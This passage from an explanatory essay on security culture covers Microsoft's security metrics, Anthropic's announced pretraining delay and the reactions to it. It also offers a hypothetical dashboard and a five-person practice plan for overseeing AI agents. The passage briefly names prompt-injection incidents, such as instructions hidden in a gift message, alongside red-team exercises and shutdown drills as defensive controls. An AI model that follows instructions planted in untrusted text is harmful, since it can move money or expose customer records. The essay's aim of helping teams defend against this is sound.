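Most of these are technical controls, which probably make Microsoft harder to attack. But they don't show how many attackers still got in, or whether Microsoft would now notice an intruder before a customer did. Its failure to do that was one of the panel's main complaints. Another Microsoft document, *Operationalizing security*, distinguishes "getting green" from "staying green", because a system that meets its target today can slip back later.

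The figure that comes closest to measuring culture is in Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025), which records a nine-point rise in engineers' sentiment about security since February 2024. The rise may be real, but security became part of performance reviews between the two dates, which gave engineers a reason to answer more favourably, particularly if they doubted the survey was anonymous.

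### Anthropic's delay

A costly signal is an action that reveals someone's priorities because a person with different priorities wouldn't take it. Anthropic may have sent one on 30 November 2026, when Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, for its next model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to this work and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

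Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei's phrase "costly delays" and notes that Anthropic had gone public only 11 days earlier, so it also has to satisfy investors. Outsiders can't easily check the cost. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is finished. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also came out ten days before the listing. The shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines, though index funds were also due to buy them that day.

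Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had already reported a delay of more than a month in its October filing for a stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The delay is therefore more certain than what Anthropic gave up for it. Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the short term, and sometimes doesn't.

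In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues for a much longer AI slowdown. The group thinks that making the risks very small would take many years and, because the US lead over China is much shorter than that, probably international coordination. It calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible.

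Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that such a wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

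Six weeks can still be useful for security. If 100 people work on it for just those weeks, they do 600 weeks of work, or more than 11 years' worth. The delay may also have more influence inside Anthropic than outside, because employees can see which colleagues changed jobs and which project waited. An engineer who wants to hold back a release next year can cite it as a precedent. But the chief executive announced this delay, so it doesn't show that a junior engineer's objection would have had the same result.

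### A dashboard for ten agents

Suppose the shop now runs ten agents and reviews six measures every quarter.

| Measure | Last quarter | This quarter | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who say they could delay a launch without harming their career | 8 of 12 | 8 of 10 | Two people who disagreed have left |
| Known agents that are in the register | 9 of 9 | 9 of 10 | Somebody searched for unregistered agents and found one |
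| Problems found before release, as a share of all problems found | 6 of 12 | 14 of 18 | Customers may not have noticed this quarter's faults yet |
| Average age of unresolved actions | 60 days | 47 days | New actions lower the average |
| Incidents with a cause the shop has seen before | 1 of 4 | 2 of 5 | The result depends on how broadly the team defines a cause |
| Near misses reported by staff | 4 | 12 | There may be more danger, or more honesty |

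The survey result rose from 67 to 80 per cent without anybody changing their mind, so the shop should report how many people joined, left or didn't answer. It should also ask about specific situations, since almost everyone will agree that security matters. In a team this small, people can often guess who gave which answer, so a private conversation with someone who is leaving may be more informative than the survey.

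The register looks worse this quarter, but the shop knows more than it did. The shop should register the tenth agent or disable that agent's credentials, and keep searching the same way every quarter so that later figures are comparable.

The share of problems found before release should ideally rise as reviews improve. But a team can also raise it by recording every typo it catches before launch, so it should count only problems above a set severity. It should also compare releases at the same age, such as 90 days after launch, because people have had more time to find problems in older ones.

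The average age of unresolved actions can fall even when old ones are being neglected. Last quarter the shop had four open actions with an average age of 60 days. Ninety days later, all four are still open and their average age is 150 days, but the team has added 11 actions that average ten days old, which brings the overall average down to 47 days. The age of the oldest high-priority action would have given a clearer warning.

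Counting repeat causes is useful only if the categories stay the same, and the count depends on how broad they are. Most attacks will count as repeats if the category is "prompt injection", but almost none will if it is "instructions in a gift message". The shop could classify incidents by the control that failed, such as "untrusted text reached the model" or "nobody received the alert", because it can fix these.

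To interpret the near-miss reports, the shop needs a count that doesn't depend on what staff choose to report. Suppose support workers see every refund that the payment system rejects and must report each one, and their reports rise from 4 to 12 between two quarters. If the system rejected 40 refunds in each quarter, the share that staff reported rose from 10 to 30 per cent, which suggests they became more honest or attentive. If rejections rose from 40 to 120, staff still reported 10 per cent, and the agents are probably causing more trouble or facing more attacks.

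The shop can also plant harmless faults during drills and count how many of them staff report. If staff report six out of ten, the true reporting rate could be from about 26 to 88 per cent, so the shop should combine the results of several drills before drawing conclusions.

None of these measures should directly determine anyone's bonus. If the support lead earns more for keeping near misses below five, the shop will probably receive fewer than five reports, however many near misses the agents have. Managers can reward people for finishing an important fix, provided someone else has tested it.

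### Does culture predict security?

The evidence that culture affects whether people follow security rules is stronger than the evidence that it reduces vulnerabilities. *The Social Psychology of Software Security (Psycurity)* (Gren and Feldt, 2024) cites a 2019 meta-analysis of why employees follow information security policies. Personal ethics, attitudes and beliefs about what others expect mattered much more than the inconvenience of the rules or the severity of the threat.

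That research is mostly about ordinary employees and their company's rules, and much of it relies on people's own reports of their behaviour or intentions. Someone who wants to appear responsible may report both a good attitude and good compliance. Following a policy also doesn't guarantee secure software, since a developer can complete every required step and still give the refund agent too much access.

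There is much less research on software teams. Gren and Feldt found only one study of individual psychology in secure software development, by Larios-Vargas and colleagues, and one of social psychology. They suggest that software teams could learn from high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers, by regularly discussing possible failures and letting expertise outweigh rank. But they list the effect of these habits on vulnerabilities and incidents as a question for future research. The results from AWS's champion programme are suggestive, but its champions were volunteers, which may partly explain the results.

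Even a strong correlation between culture and security could have several explanations. Experienced engineers may both value security and write safer code. A team that has had few incidents by luck may be cheerful and therefore rate its culture highly. A careful team may look worse than a careless one because it searches harder and finds more vulnerabilities.

A company could avoid some of these problems by surveying its teams in January and having the same outside testers spend a week attacking each team's agent in June. The June results couldn't influence the survey answers, and the number of flaws found would no longer depend on how hard each team looked. With only ten teams, however, the correlation between the survey and test results would have to exceed about 0.63, where 1 is a perfect match, to make chance an unlikely explanation. To test whether culture affects security, the company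 would have to change something, such as how it treats delayed launches, in a randomly chosen half of its teams before the rest.

### What it costs, and a version for five people

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) says the company's security effort had by April 2025 taken the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months, and calls it the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* had already rejected a similar claim, because the company's 2002 security push forced it to halt development of its core software and this one did not. Thurrott nevertheless thought Microsoft seemed sincere about improving.

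A team of five can't afford a board or a full-time security specialist, but it can do a smaller version of each practice. The hours below are estimated totals for all five people.

| Practice | Version for five people | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Register and review | One shared page lists every agent; someone who didn't build the agent approves it | 4 |
| Champion | One person takes the role for six months, then hands it over | 4 |
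| Change review | A second person reads every change to prompts, tools and permissions, and checks the eval results | 8 |
| Red-team exercise and shutdown drill | Everyone spends an afternoon on them each quarter | 7 |
| Reports and postmortems | Ten minutes in the weekly meeting, and a one-page analysis when something surprising happens | 7 |
| Measures | The age of the oldest important action, and the number of near misses | 1 |

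This adds up to 31 hours a month, about 4 per cent of the 800 hours that five people work. Building the technical limits takes extra time at the start. The team should build them first, because a cap in the payment system and a separate account for each agent keep working in weeks when nobody has time for a meeting.

Independence is harder to arrange, because in a company this small the founder often sets the deadline, approves the launch and decides everybody's pay. A worried developer then has nobody else to turn to. Before a launch date is set, the founder can agree in writing to a few conditions that always stop a launch, such as a missing cap or an untested shutdown. Anyone on the team should also be able to hold a release for one working day without giving proof. For an agent that handles money or customer records, the team could pay an outside engineer for a day's review before launch.

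In a busy month, the team can skip the measures and postpone the red-team afternoon. It should still have a second person review changes to permissions, since that takes only a few minutes and one careless permission can expose every customer record. The founder should write down what the team skipped and when it will resume, so that these exceptions don't become permanent.
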